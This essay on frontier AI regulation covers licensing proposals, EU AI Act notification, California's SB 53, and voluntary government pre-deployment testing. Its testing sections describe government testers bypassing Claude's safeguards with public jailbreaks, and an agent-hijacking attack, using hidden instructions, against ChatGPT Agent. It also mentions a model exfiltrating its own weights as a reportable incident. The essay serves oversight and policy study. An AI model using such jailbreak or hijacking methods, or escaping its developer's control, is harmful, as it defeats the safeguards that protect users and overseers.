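A month before the proposed rule appeared, Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) described a regime in which developers would need permission both to train a large model and to deploy it. He based it mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft. A hypothetical Federal AI Administration, which he places in the Department of Energy, would oversee any model whose developer planned to use more than 10²⁶ operations in pre-training and fine-tuning combined.

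The process begins with a stage much like pre-notification. While engineers are still choosing a design, the developer talks informally to the agency about which features and abilities it could later show to be safe. Both sides can then start work on any new tests they will need and discuss a timetable. The developer has good reason to take part because it will later need the agency's permission to train the model. The stage ends when the developer reports how much compute it intends to use. The agency could also take on a project slightly below the compute threshold, or one with an unusual design.

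The developer next submits a Training Authorization Application, which has five parts:

- **Model details:** a full specification of the model's architecture and training data, and where the developer plans to deploy it.
- **Training timeline:** the precise number of operations, and a schedule for pre-training and each later technique.
- **Checkpoint capability estimates:** predicted test scores at several points during training, with a tolerance range and the reasoning behind them.
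- **Safety measures:** regular tests during training, and protections strong enough for a model somewhat more capable than the developer expects.
- **Site certification and security:** data centres that can withstand the kind of attackers the model is likely to attract.

A board of officials and independent experts reviews the application. It can inspect sites, demand more information and consult other specialists. It examines the capability estimates most closely, because these determine how much safety and security the project needs. The board will probably refuse the application if it can't verify the developer's reasoning. If it is satisfied, the agency issues the authorisation and the developer can start.

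During training, the developer tests saved versions of the model and compares the scores with its predictions. Suppose Larkfield predicted that its model would solve 30 to 40% of a set of hacking problems a third of the way through training, but it solves 60%. Larkfield must revise its predictions for the rest of the run and may have to tighten security. The board can pause training if it would not have authorised a run with the new predictions.

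Larkfield therefore has a reason to predict accurately, since predicting too little risks a pause and predicting too much means paying for protection it doesn't need. But it could avoid both by giving a very wide range, and Salvador would accept wide ranges for particularly novel models, which are the ones about which officials most need a precise answer.

Meanwhile the agency and the developer draw up a "certification basis", a list of requirements for the finished model, and the developer plans tests for each requirement. Officials get full access to the trained model and repeat a sample of the tests. Salvador suggests officials keep their choice of tests secret. If the model passes, the agency specifies how the developer may deploy it, and any other deployment is illegal.

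### Which parts assume a fixed design

Much of the application depends on Larkfield knowing in advance what it will build. Salvador expects it to have a final design by this stage and thinks developers can calculate the best use of compute beforehand. That is reasonable for pre-training, but the authorisation includes a breakdown of total compute, so Larkfield would presumably have to return to the agency for any unplanned reinforcement learning. This would happen more often as more of a model's ability comes from post-training.

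The model must also stay the same during the final tests. If Larkfield fine-tunes it to correct a failure, the company must repeat a large sample of the tests it has already run. Salvador assumed that developers release a new generation every one or two years, which leaves time for this. A company that updated its model every month would find it very hard to finish one certification before the next began.

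The scheme also allows for surprises. Larkfield can revise its capability estimates, and the agency can add requirements if an unexpected ability appears during training. After deployment, Larkfield tells the agency when it plans to fine-tune the model to fix a safety problem, and officials repeat some tests while customers keep using it. A voluntary consultation could include these features without giving the agency the power to refuse permission.

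Enforcement is harder. Salvador lists unauthorised use of a model inside the company among the main problems. The agency could inspect sites, but it would still have to find out that staff were using the model.

### Belfield's path from notice to permission

Belfield's proposal, written in 2024 and posted online in July 2025, would introduce similar controls gradually, moving from notification to risk assessment and perhaps to permission. The risk assessment might be a structured argument that a training run was acceptably safe, like the "safety cases" that nuclear plants need, and independent assessors could comment on it. At the last stage, a run would go ahead only if regulators were assured that the risks were low enough. Governments could enforce this by letting only compliant companies accumulate large numbers of advanced chips.

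Belfield argues, without giving figures, that this would add little work. He says a frontier run is expensive and companies already assess its risks, so sharing that assessment "would not represent a significant additional burden".

The Commerce Department estimated in its proposal that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year across all new respondents. If only five companies had to report, each would need 1,000 hours, or about half a year's work for one person. At an assumed $200 an hour, that would cost each company $200,000 a year. Salvador puts the cost of training the most capable models of 2024 at more than $100 million, so reporting would cost roughly 0.2% as much as training one of them. A full safety case would take more work, but even ten times as much work would cost only about 2% as much as training.

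Belfield is therefore probably right about the cost of sharing a document that already exists. His claim also assumes that the company's assessment meets best practice, and it might not. He notes that no company then met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, a level meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. If regulators had insisted on that level, companies would have had to pay for much better security as well as share the document.

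Sharing an assessment with officials may also make it less useful. Employees who know officials will read it may record their doubts elsewhere and ask lawyers to check the wording. The company would then have to maintain two versions, and officials would see the more cautiously worded one.

Waiting for permission would cost far more than any of the paperwork. If Larkfield was paying $1 million a day for chips it couldn't use, a 30-day review would cost it $30 million. A company that only has to notify the government can train while officials read the notice. Belfield's claim is therefore plausible for the early steps, but much less plausible for pre-approval, unless the review ends before the chips are ready.

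### Licensing and free speech

A requirement to get permission also raises a constitutional question, which bears on the licensing bill of late 2026. The First Amendment restricts the government's power to limit speech, and American courts are especially suspicious of a "prior restraint", which stops people from publishing something instead of penalising them afterwards. If a model or its output counts as speech, requiring a licence to release it may be a prior restraint.

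The closest precedents concern software. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program that he could not export without a licence. A federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint on source code, the version of a program that people write and read. The court later withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules, so the ruling is not a binding precedent.

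Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the training algorithms that engineers write and discuss, but not a model's weights, which are instructions to a machine. They expect courts to protect text that people produce with a model. Even so, they believe a licensing scheme could survive a First Amendment challenge if it sets clear standards, requires prompt decisions, lets courts review refusals and makes the government justify them.

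The strength of the justification the government needs would depend on what the licence is for. If courts think a safety test concerns what a model can do, the government needs an important interest and a rule substantially related to it. If they think the test concerns what the model says, such as instructions for making a biological weapon, the government needs a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule. Mark and Scher think national security could meet the stricter standard. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government forbid a charity to teach peaceful conflict resolution to two designated terrorist groups. The Court did not require proof that either group was about to attack the United States.

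Critics reply that a language model's function is to produce expression, so its function can't be separated from its expression as a building's fire exits can be from its decoration. A test of the model's behaviour is largely a test of its text, and training the model to pass can change its answers on unrelated subjects. Eugene Volokh, a legal scholar whom Mark and Scher cite, emphasises the rights of listeners. The Supreme Court has protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda, so a model's output might deserve protection even if the model has no rights. Mark and Scher answer that safety tests aim at dangerous conduct, but they admit that a model's speech is hard to distinguish from its conduct.

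The critics' argument seems stronger when applied to a licence to release a model than to a licence to train one, since a company that trains a model privately has not yet published anything. But a court might take into account that a company cannot release a model it was never allowed to train.

Even if a scheme were lawful, its standards would be hard to keep clear and up to date. Mark and Scher write that a significant federal rule can spend up to 90 days in White House review, then 30 to 60 days open for public comment, then up to 90 days in a second review. The total can reach 240 days, not counting the time to draft the rule and answer the comments. Congress could shorten the process.

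A non-binding consultation makes the constitutional issue less serious because Larkfield can release its model even if officials object. If the consultation is also voluntary, Larkfield can't complain that the government is forcing it to speak, as it might if reports were compulsory.

Officials can still turn advice into a restraint by attaching a threat. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of titles it thought unsuitable for young people. The commission had no power to ban a book, but its notices mentioned possible prosecution, and police officers visited to ask what the distributors had done. The Supreme Court held that the commission's practice was an unconstitutional prior restraint. Officials who advised Larkfield to delay a release while hinting at lost government contracts might face the same objection.

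## Duties to inform regulators in the European Union and US states, 2024 to 2026

The European Union had already written a similar duty into law when President Trump revoked the American reporting order in January 2025. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires developers of very large models to notify the European Commission, sometimes before training starts. In September 2025 California passed a law requiring large developers to send the state confidential summaries of some of their risks, and New York and Illinois followed with related laws. Officials now receive information they previously got only if a company volunteered it, but they rarely have to reply.

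### When the European duty starts

Article 51 of the AI Act creates a class of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model belongs to this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP meets the first condition.

*Article 52* of the EU AI Act gives providers two weeks to notify the European Commission. That period can start before a model meets the condition for notification, as soon as "it becomes known that it will be met". A provider is any company, including an American one, that offers its model in the EU under its own name. Internal use can also bring a model under the Act, for example if the company needs the model to run a service for European customers.

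A developer usually knows early that it will exceed the compute threshold. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission notes that companies allocate chips to a large training run before it begins, and expects them to estimate the total compute by then too. If the estimate is above the threshold, the two-week notification period starts. If it is below, the company must keep monitoring its compute for as long as the model exists, and notify the Commission if the total exceeds the threshold or is going to.

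A company that finishes its estimate the day before training could still notify almost two weeks into the run. It doesn't have to wait for a reply before it starts.

The notification can be very short, because the Commission mainly wants the amount of compute, to two significant figures, and an explanation of how the company calculated it. Larkfield could write "1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP", attach its calculations, and leave out the model's purpose and possible dangerous abilities.

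### What counts as training compute

Earlier, Larkfield estimated its compute from the size of its model and the amount of data. The guidelines also allow an estimate based on hardware, which multiplies the number of chips, the time in seconds, each chip's maximum speed and the share of that speed the chips actually reach. If Larkfield uses 35,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, for 100 days at 40% of their maximum, the result is:

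35,000 × 8.64 million × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

As a general rule, companies count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes generating private training data with another model, even if the company throws most of the data away. Suppose Larkfield uses a model with 1 trillion active parameters to write 5 trillion tokens of practice problems, and trains on the best tenth. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on one takes about six:

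Writing: 2 × 10¹² × 5 × 10¹² = 1 × 10²⁵
Training: 6 × 10¹² × 0.5 × 10¹² = 0.3 × 10²⁵

If Larkfield counted only the training, it would report less than a quarter of the 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP that the guidelines require.

When counting training compute, companies may leave out testing, red-teaming and failed experiments. If they train a smaller model on the output of a larger "parent" model, a technique called distillation, they may also leave out the compute that trained the parent. A distilled model can therefore be very capable and still fall below the threshold. The Commission can designate such a model itself, but only if it knows the model exists.

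The Commission treats later changes to a model differently depending on who makes them. If the original developer continues to train a model, the Commission considers it the same model from the start of the large pre-training run until the end of its use. Larkfield's unplanned reinforcement learning therefore adds to the model's total training compute but doesn't create a new model that requires notification. Larkfield must keep assessing the model's risks and update its documents.

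If a different company modifies the model, that company normally becomes a provider with its own duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute. For Larkfield's original model, a third is 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A company that can't find out or estimate the original figure uses a third of the legal threshold instead, about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The Commission admits that few modifications currently reach these levels. Someone could remove a model's safeguards with far less compute, so compute is a particularly poor indicator of a modification's risk.

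### Disputing the classification

A company that crosses the threshold can argue in its notification that its model poses no systemic risk. It has to prove this, and it can't rely on safeguards it has added or plans to add. The Commission recommends submitting actual or forecast test scores, the model's design, the number of parameters and the training methods.

The Commission must decide whether to accept the argument and must give its reasons. Before rejecting it, officials send the company a draft decision, let it respond and give it access to the file. The company's duties continue in the meantime. A company whose argument is accepted must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially or if its information proves seriously incomplete or wrong.

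A company that disputes its classification therefore tells officials much more about its plans than one that simply notifies, and it gets a reasoned answer. But the Commission decides only whether the stricter rules apply, not whether Larkfield's training plan is sensible, and neither Article 52 nor the guidelines set a deadline for its answer.

### What signatories of the code send

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary code that companies can sign and follow to show they comply with the Act. Independent experts drafted its Safety and Security chapter, which covers models with systemic risk. In a statement in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *AI Act Documents*, an online collection of texts on the Act, the chairs of the drafting groups say they assumed these rules would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. Companies that don't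 sign must show another way that they comply, and the Commission warns that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

Each signatory writes a safety framework describing how it tests for serious risks, what level of risk it accepts, and which safeguards it will add as its models become more dangerous. In the framework, the company also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached so far. This estimate is the closest thing in the code to an early warning of a dangerous capability. The company can give a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and the code recognises that information about future plans may change.

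The framework must also explain whether and how governments and other outsiders influence the company's decisions to continue developing, using or selling a model. A company could apparently answer that they have no influence.

A signatory must finish its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. It must then give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, within five business days. Because the four-week deadline runs from notification, the office might not see the framework until after training has begun.

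Companies review their frameworks at least every 12 months after release, and sooner if they have reason to think the framework no longer works or that they aren't following it. Reasons include a serious incident, a near miss or a significant change in a model's abilities. They send each update to the AI Office within five business days, with a list of what changed and why.

Signatories put test results in a separate Model Report, which is normally due by the time the model goes on the market. They generally update the report at least every six months for their most capable models. So the code requires companies to test models throughout development, but not to send officials each result as it comes in.

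### Informal talks during training

The July 2025 guidelines say the AI Office encourages "close informal cooperation" with companies while they train their models, in the hope that this will help them comply with the rules and release their models on time. The European Commission's web page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* goes slightly further, saying that companies releasing models after August 2025 "are expected to informally collaborate" with the office's technical staff.

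This is an invitation to pre-notification, but a much vaguer one than merging companies get. The AI guidelines set out neither a procedure for the talks nor how far a company can rely on what staff tell it.

It is also unclear how often providers accept the invitation. EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models* repeats the Commission's promise that the AI Office would "work closely with providers" during the first year, but that is a statement of intent. There is no well-documented public example of a company changing a training plan after such a talk, though confidentiality might hide such cases.

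### Confidentiality and enforcement in the EU

The Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets, confidential business information and public security. Companies submit their documents through EU SEND, a secure platform. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the same protections. Article 52 doesn't specify whether the list should include models still in training, which matters to a company that wants to keep a model's existence secret.

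For the first year the Commission could not enforce any of these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, test models itself, require a company to reduce a risk, and order a model off the market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

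The Commission now has more leverage in informal talks, because it can formally demand an answer if a company declines to give one. Officials still need to know enough to ask, and incident reports are one way they find out. Providers must report serious incidents, which the Commission says include serious cybersecurity breaches involving the model, such as a model copying its own parameters out of the company.

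The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds that the scope of the duty to report incidents is uncertain because it depends heavily on the definition of a serious incident. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a library of software packages, and has not said whether it told the AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal the following month. If companies and lawyers can't agree on whether a break-in must be reported, officials can hardly rely on the duty to learn about worrying test results. The institute recommends interpreting the duty in light of its purpose and giving companies stronger incentives to report voluntarily.

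### California's confidential summaries

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in the revoked federal order. Unlike the draft federal rule, it explicitly counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total, so Larkfield's rival could not avoid coverage by describing its pre-training and reinforcement learning as two separate runs.

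Most of the law's duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, a summary of its risk assessments. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control.

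The summaries are due every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses and gives the office in writing. The law doesn't define "reasonable" or provide for the office to reject the schedule.

The duty covers only assessments the company makes, so a company that makes none has nothing to summarise. SB 53 partly closes this gap by requiring the company's published framework to describe how it assesses and manages the risks of internal use, and by allowing fines if the company does not follow it. But the company writes the framework itself, and a vague one would commit it to few specific tests.

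Only staff with a specific need to know may read the summaries, which are exempt from the state's public records law. An earlier version of the bill would have made companies publish these assessments, and the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists this change among several that weakened the bill. Lawmakers also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation.

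The law forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. The ban isn't limited to published documents or formal filings, so it appears to cover the summaries, and perhaps also what Larkfield's staff tell officials in a voluntary conversation. That would go further than EU merger control, where the fines don't cover early drafts as such.

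The maximum penalty is small, however. It equals one day of computing for a company that pays $1 million a day for chips, as Larkfield did in the earlier example. If there were a 10% chance that the state would discover a false summary and win the full penalty, the expected cost would be $100,000. Only the Attorney General can sue. Employee reports may be a stronger deterrent, because the law protects staff responsible for managing serious risks if they report a substantial danger or a violation to the authorities.

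### New York and Illinois

New York enacted its Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025. According to IAPP's *The new frontier*, an amendment signed in March 2026 brought it largely into line with California's law. The act takes effect in January 2027. For early disclosure, the main difference is that New York will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California unless lives are in immediate danger. New York is also creating an office to oversee developers.

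Illinois passed SB 315 in July 2026. According to Dunne (2026), it is the only US law that requires independent third-party audits of AI developers' safety practices. An auditor who can see a company's internal records might discover that it never ran the tests it had promised, or that it ran them repeatedly and kept the best result. California's emergency office would struggle to learn this from a summary.

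### Larkfield's calendar

Suppose Larkfield plans to sell its model in the EU, signs the code and has enough revenue to count as a large developer in California. It decided on its training run before the European duties began on 2 August 2025. The Commission expected companies in that position to notify it within two weeks.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 15 August 2025 | Larkfield notifies the Commission, one day before the deadline |
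| 1 September | Training starts |
| 12 September | Larkfield must have finished its safety framework |
| 19 September | The AI Office must have the framework by now |
| 9 December | Pre-training ends |
| 1 January 2026 | California's law takes effect, and Larkfield chooses a quarterly schedule |
| 10 March | Tests show that the model is unexpectedly good at breaking into networks |
| 31 March | Larkfield sends California its first summary |
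| 1 June | Larkfield releases the model, sends the AI Office its Model Report and publishes a risk summary in California |
| 30 June | Larkfield sends California its second summary |
| 2 August | The Commission can now demand information and impose fines |

The March discovery might reach California after three weeks. If Larkfield had made it on 2 April, the company could have waited 89 days to report it. If Larkfield decided that the danger came mainly from customers misusing the model, the finding would not belong in a summary about internal use, and California would learn of it when Larkfield published its risk summary on release. The discovery is not a "critical safety incident" either, because nobody has been harmed and the model hasn't deceived its developer.

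In Europe, such a change in the model's abilities could require Larkfield to review its framework. If it revised the framework, the AI Office would receive the new version soon after. But a framework describes procedures, and Larkfield could tighten its security rules without mentioning the test score that prompted the change. The code would not clearly require Larkfield to send the score before the Model Report on 1 June, 83 days after the discovery.

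Larkfield could therefore meet every deadline and still not tell officials the most important fact about its model in time for them to influence how the company used it internally. It could call the AI Office in March, but that would be voluntary.

### Must officials reply?

The Commission has to give a reasoned answer when a company disputes its classification, but it has no general duty to comment on a notification, a framework or a Model Report. California's emergency office must review reports of critical safety incidents, but SB 53 doesn't require it to review the summaries of internal risk, ask questions about them or tell the company what it thinks. The US committee that screens foreign investment, by contrast, sometimes has to comment on a draft by a deadline.

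Both systems are therefore closer to compulsory reporting than to consultation. The European system comes closer to consultation than California's because the Commission invites informal talks and has the power to follow them up. California's office can read that a company is worried about its own model, but SB 53 does not let the office demand the full assessment or test the model.

Defenders of SB 53 can reply that it has a different purpose. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by a group led by Scott Singer, presents the law as a way to gather evidence for future policy. In its account, the state trusts companies to manage their risks and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. The law's wording supports the description of trust better than that of verification, at least for internal use, where the state sees only a summary. The report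 acknowledges that California needs stronger ways to evaluate models and more information about serious incidents.

*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, argues that "mere transparency is insufficient". That objection seems strongest when a danger is discovered during development, because evidence for future policy comes too late to affect the project.

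It is too early to say much about results. The Carnegie report, published in November 2026, still leaves basic matters for California to decide, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and which incident reports need attention first. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published three weeks earlier, describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A state can have all three without its officials discussing a developer's plans with that developer.

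Outsiders will learn little more from the official statistics. From January 2027, California's emergency office must publish an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, with names removed. SB 53 doesn't require the office to disclose how many summaries of internal risk it received, whether anyone read them, or whether a company changed its plans as a result.

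## Voluntary testing agreements with governments, 2024 to May 2026

Under a testing agreement, government officials test a company's model themselves, often before its public release, whereas California's emergency office reads the company's summary of its own tests. Several leading developers have signed such agreements with the US government, and some also give unreleased models to the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The companies take part voluntarily, and the agreements give the testers no known power to stop a release.

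### What the companies agreed to

In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), part of NIST, signed separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the memoranda give the institute access to each company's major new models before and after public release. The institute also planned to suggest safety improvements, working closely with its British counterpart. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the memoranda as not legally binding.

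Most of what the public knows about the terms comes from short announcements like this one. NIST didn't define a "major" model or say how long before release a company must hand one over.

The agreements outlasted President Biden's reporting order. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and later renegotiated its agreements. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the renegotiated terms reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan, but does not specify which terms changed. The secretary had also made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in government for testing, so developers had a known contact for early questions.

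Within a week the announcement had disappeared. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* reported on 11 May that the link led to an error page and later to CAISI's own website, and that the reason was unclear. In June a Wall Street Journal story, carried by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, cited unnamed sources who said White House officials had told CAISI to take the announcement down while they completed an executive order. This explanation is less certain than the removal itself. Neither report suggests that the agreements had ended.

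### The joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

In their first joint test under these arrangements, which is also one of the best documented, the US and British institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October 2024. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* refers only to a "limited period" of access. But the release came 54 days after NIST announced its agreement with Anthropic, so the American testers probably had less than eight weeks.

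They had to spend some of that time getting their own tests to work. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe running draft tests on a practice set of tasks and checking the results by hand for faults that might have held the model back. They then adjusted the prompts and software and ran the full tests. For many tasks the model worked as an agent. The testers' software described the task and the available tools, then ran each command the model proposed on an isolated virtual computer and showed the model the result, until the model finished or ran out of steps.

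The institutes compared the new model with its predecessor and with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview:

| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best of the other models |
|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public cybersecurity challenges | 32.5% | 35% |
| UK: cybersecurity tasks at "apprentice" level | 36% | 29% |
| US: improving other AI models, where 100% is the best that humans achieved | 57% | 48% |
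| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% |

Some of these differences are too small to mean much. If each American cyber challenge counts simply as solved or unsolved, the new model solved 13 of the 40 and the best of the others solved 14. The standard error, which estimates how much a score would vary with a different sample of similar tasks, is:

√(0.325 × 0.675 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.074, or 7.4 percentage points

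The gap was only 2.5 points. The comparison with OpenAI's models is also less fair because the testers had tuned their software to suit Claude, partly to avoid underestimating any new danger.

The American testers gave the model multiple-choice questions about practical biology research. It did much worse than human experts on most of them, but with bioinformatics tools it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. A developer that tested the model only without tools would have missed this. The British institute also tested biology but did not publish the results.

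The fourth subject was the model's safeguards. When the American testers made harmful requests directly, the model gave no real help 98% of the time. But in most cases they could get past the safeguards with publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. An attack the British testers had developed against the previous version of the model worked on the new one without any changes. US AISI and UK AISI note that researchers had found similar weaknesses in other companies' models.

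Both institutes gave Anthropic their findings before the release, but NIST does not say whether the company changed anything in response. Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* mentions the joint test as part of the company's work with outside experts. Anthropic also reports making the model better at resisting prompt injection, an attack in which a malicious user gives a model instructions meant to change its intended behaviour. The company built its own test sets of such attacks and trained the model on hostile exchanges, so this improvement is not evidence that the joint test changed anything.

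Anthropic released a model even though government testers had routinely bypassed the safeguards on the version they examined. That decision was easier to defend for a 2024 model that could solve only about a third of the cyber tasks than it would be for one that could break into well-protected networks. The testers neither endorsed the decision nor objected to it, and they warned against reading their results as a sign that the model was "safe or appropriate for release".

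The institutes tested OpenAI's o1 next, before its release on 5 December 2024. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* again describes a limited period of access. This time US AISI and UK AISI (2024) covered three subjects and left out safeguards. They may have lacked time or access, or had other priorities. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) acknowledges the government tests but does not include their results.

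### The flaw in ChatGPT Agent

A 2025 case is better evidence that testing can change a product. In July OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which operates a web browser and other software for a user. OpenAI had given CAISI staff early access so they could learn how the system worked, and they continued testing after the release.

That September, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws that the company's engineers at first thought other protections would keep an attacker from using. CAISI's testers then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the remote computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of receiving the report.

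CAISI found the problem after release, but early access still helped because the testers already understood the system. They also needed their knowledge of both ordinary software security and attacks on AI models. The company had looked at the same flaws and underestimated them.

This problem was unusually easy to fix, though. Engineers can often repair a software flaw in a day, but removing an ability a model acquired in training is harder. The account also comes from OpenAI, and companies have more reason to publicise a quick repair than a warning they ignored. Anthropic reported in the same month that American and British testers had found weaknesses in its safeguards, including one that led it to redesign them, but this too is the company's own account.

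### More than 40 evaluations

NIST announced in May 2026 that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. If the count starts with the first agreements in August 2024, that is about two a month, which is respectable for a small office. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's.

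The total doesn't show how many evaluations took place before release, because NIST counted pre-release tests together with later assessments and perhaps other research. NIST also did not make clear whether the 40 include evaluations that CAISI did without the developer's help, such as the one it published in September 2025 on models that the Chinese company DeepSeek had already made available for anyone to download. Nor did NIST say how many different models CAISI tested, and one model might account for several evaluations.

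A more serious omission is what companies did with the results. The published total would be 40 whether companies had fixed most of the significant problems found before release or none of them. CAISI could report how many evaluations came before release, how many of those found a significant problem, and how many problems led to a fix or a delay, without naming a company or describing a flaw.

### Differences in access

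An evaluation can range from a few days of questions to months of work with a specially prepared model. It also matters whether the testers get a version with its safeguards removed. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a set of hacking tasks but refuses to attempt half of the set, including half of the tasks it could solve. Testers using the ordinary version would record a score of 30% and might greatly underestimate the model. An attacker who found a jailbreak, or stole the model and removed its safeguards, would get the full 60%.

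NIST reports that developers frequently provide CAISI with models that have reduced or no safeguards. This takes considerable trust, because such models are more dangerous if they leak. Testers still need the ordinary versions to check whether the safeguards work.

The May 2026 agreements also allow testing in classified settings. Officials can then use secret information about weapons or foreign hackers to design more realistic tests, and experts from other agencies can take part. However, fewer people can check the work. If the company's engineers lack security clearance, officials may be able to tell them that the model failed but not exactly how, which makes the problem harder to fix.

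Time and money limit what testers find. Many of the 2024 tests counted a task as solved if the model succeeded at least once in several attempts, because a user who can recognise a correct answer can keep trying. A model with a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten (1 − 0.9¹⁰). An attacker who makes more attempts than the testers did is therefore more likely to succeed. US AISI and UK AISI spent much less on each task than paying a human to do it would have cost, and they warned that their results might understate what the model could do. They also expected users to discover better jailbreaks after release.

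Whether test results are published has depended on the institutions involved. A company can learn from tests of its model even if the results are unpublished, but customers, researchers and other developers cannot. The technical report on Claude came out four weeks after the model, without the British biology results. According to Hindustan Times, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI in June 2026 to stop publishing its assessments while the administration implemented a new executive order. AP reported in November that CAISI had still not resumed publishing them.

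### Commitments the public terms leave out

Neither of NIST's announcements mentions a duty to tell officials about a planned training run. The 2024 agreements provide for access to models, so a model must already exist before officials can test it. Officials may hear about plans informally, but the Commerce Department's draft rule of 2024 would have given them up to six months' notice.

There is also no known duty to report changes after a test. Suppose Larkfield signs an agreement like these, discovers its model's hacking ability in March as before, gives CAISI a copy on 1 May and releases the model on 1 June. The testers will probably discover the ability themselves, which is better than reading a summary. But Larkfield's staff may have been using the model internally for two months by then, and its engineers may keep training it throughout May, so the version released on 1 June could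 be more capable than the one CAISI tested. The 2024 report on Claude warned that an updated version might produce different results, but the public terms don't require a company to submit the new version for testing.

Companies have no known duty to accept the findings or to explain why they reject them. NIST describes any improvements companies make to their products as voluntary. An agreement could require a company to respond in writing to each serious finding but let it decide whether to act. The arrangement would still be non-binding, but officials would have a record to consult if the same problem later caused harm.

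### Is the voluntary form worth keeping?

Supporters of voluntary testing can point to its speed. In 2024, American officials completed a test less than eight weeks after announcing an agreement, while the Commerce Department's compulsory reporting rule never took effect. Officials can also adapt a voluntary agreement as the technology changes, without writing a new regulation, and NIST says the May 2026 agreements were drafted with this flexibility in mind.

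It is also plausible that voluntary agreements encourage candour. Companies have handed over unreleased models and versions without safeguards, and they might resist doing so if the agency could use the results to forbid a release. But nobody has published a comparison with a compulsory scheme, and a company that gives officials full access to one model could withhold another.

The evidence of the government testers' expertise is fairly strong, since CAISI found an attack that OpenAI's engineers had missed. The institutes also learn from each other. For example, the American testers used an attack developed in Britain. OpenAI has asked the government to give CAISI more money and responsibility, but a company's support for its own examiner is weak evidence that the examiner is tough enough.

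However, the agreements cannot compel a company to take part. At the British AI safety summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed to government testing before release, but Politico reported in April 2024 that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had not yet given the British institute such access. Anthropic and OpenAI did so later that year. NIST's two announcements name five developers. Meta is not one of them, though it may have other arrangements with the government.

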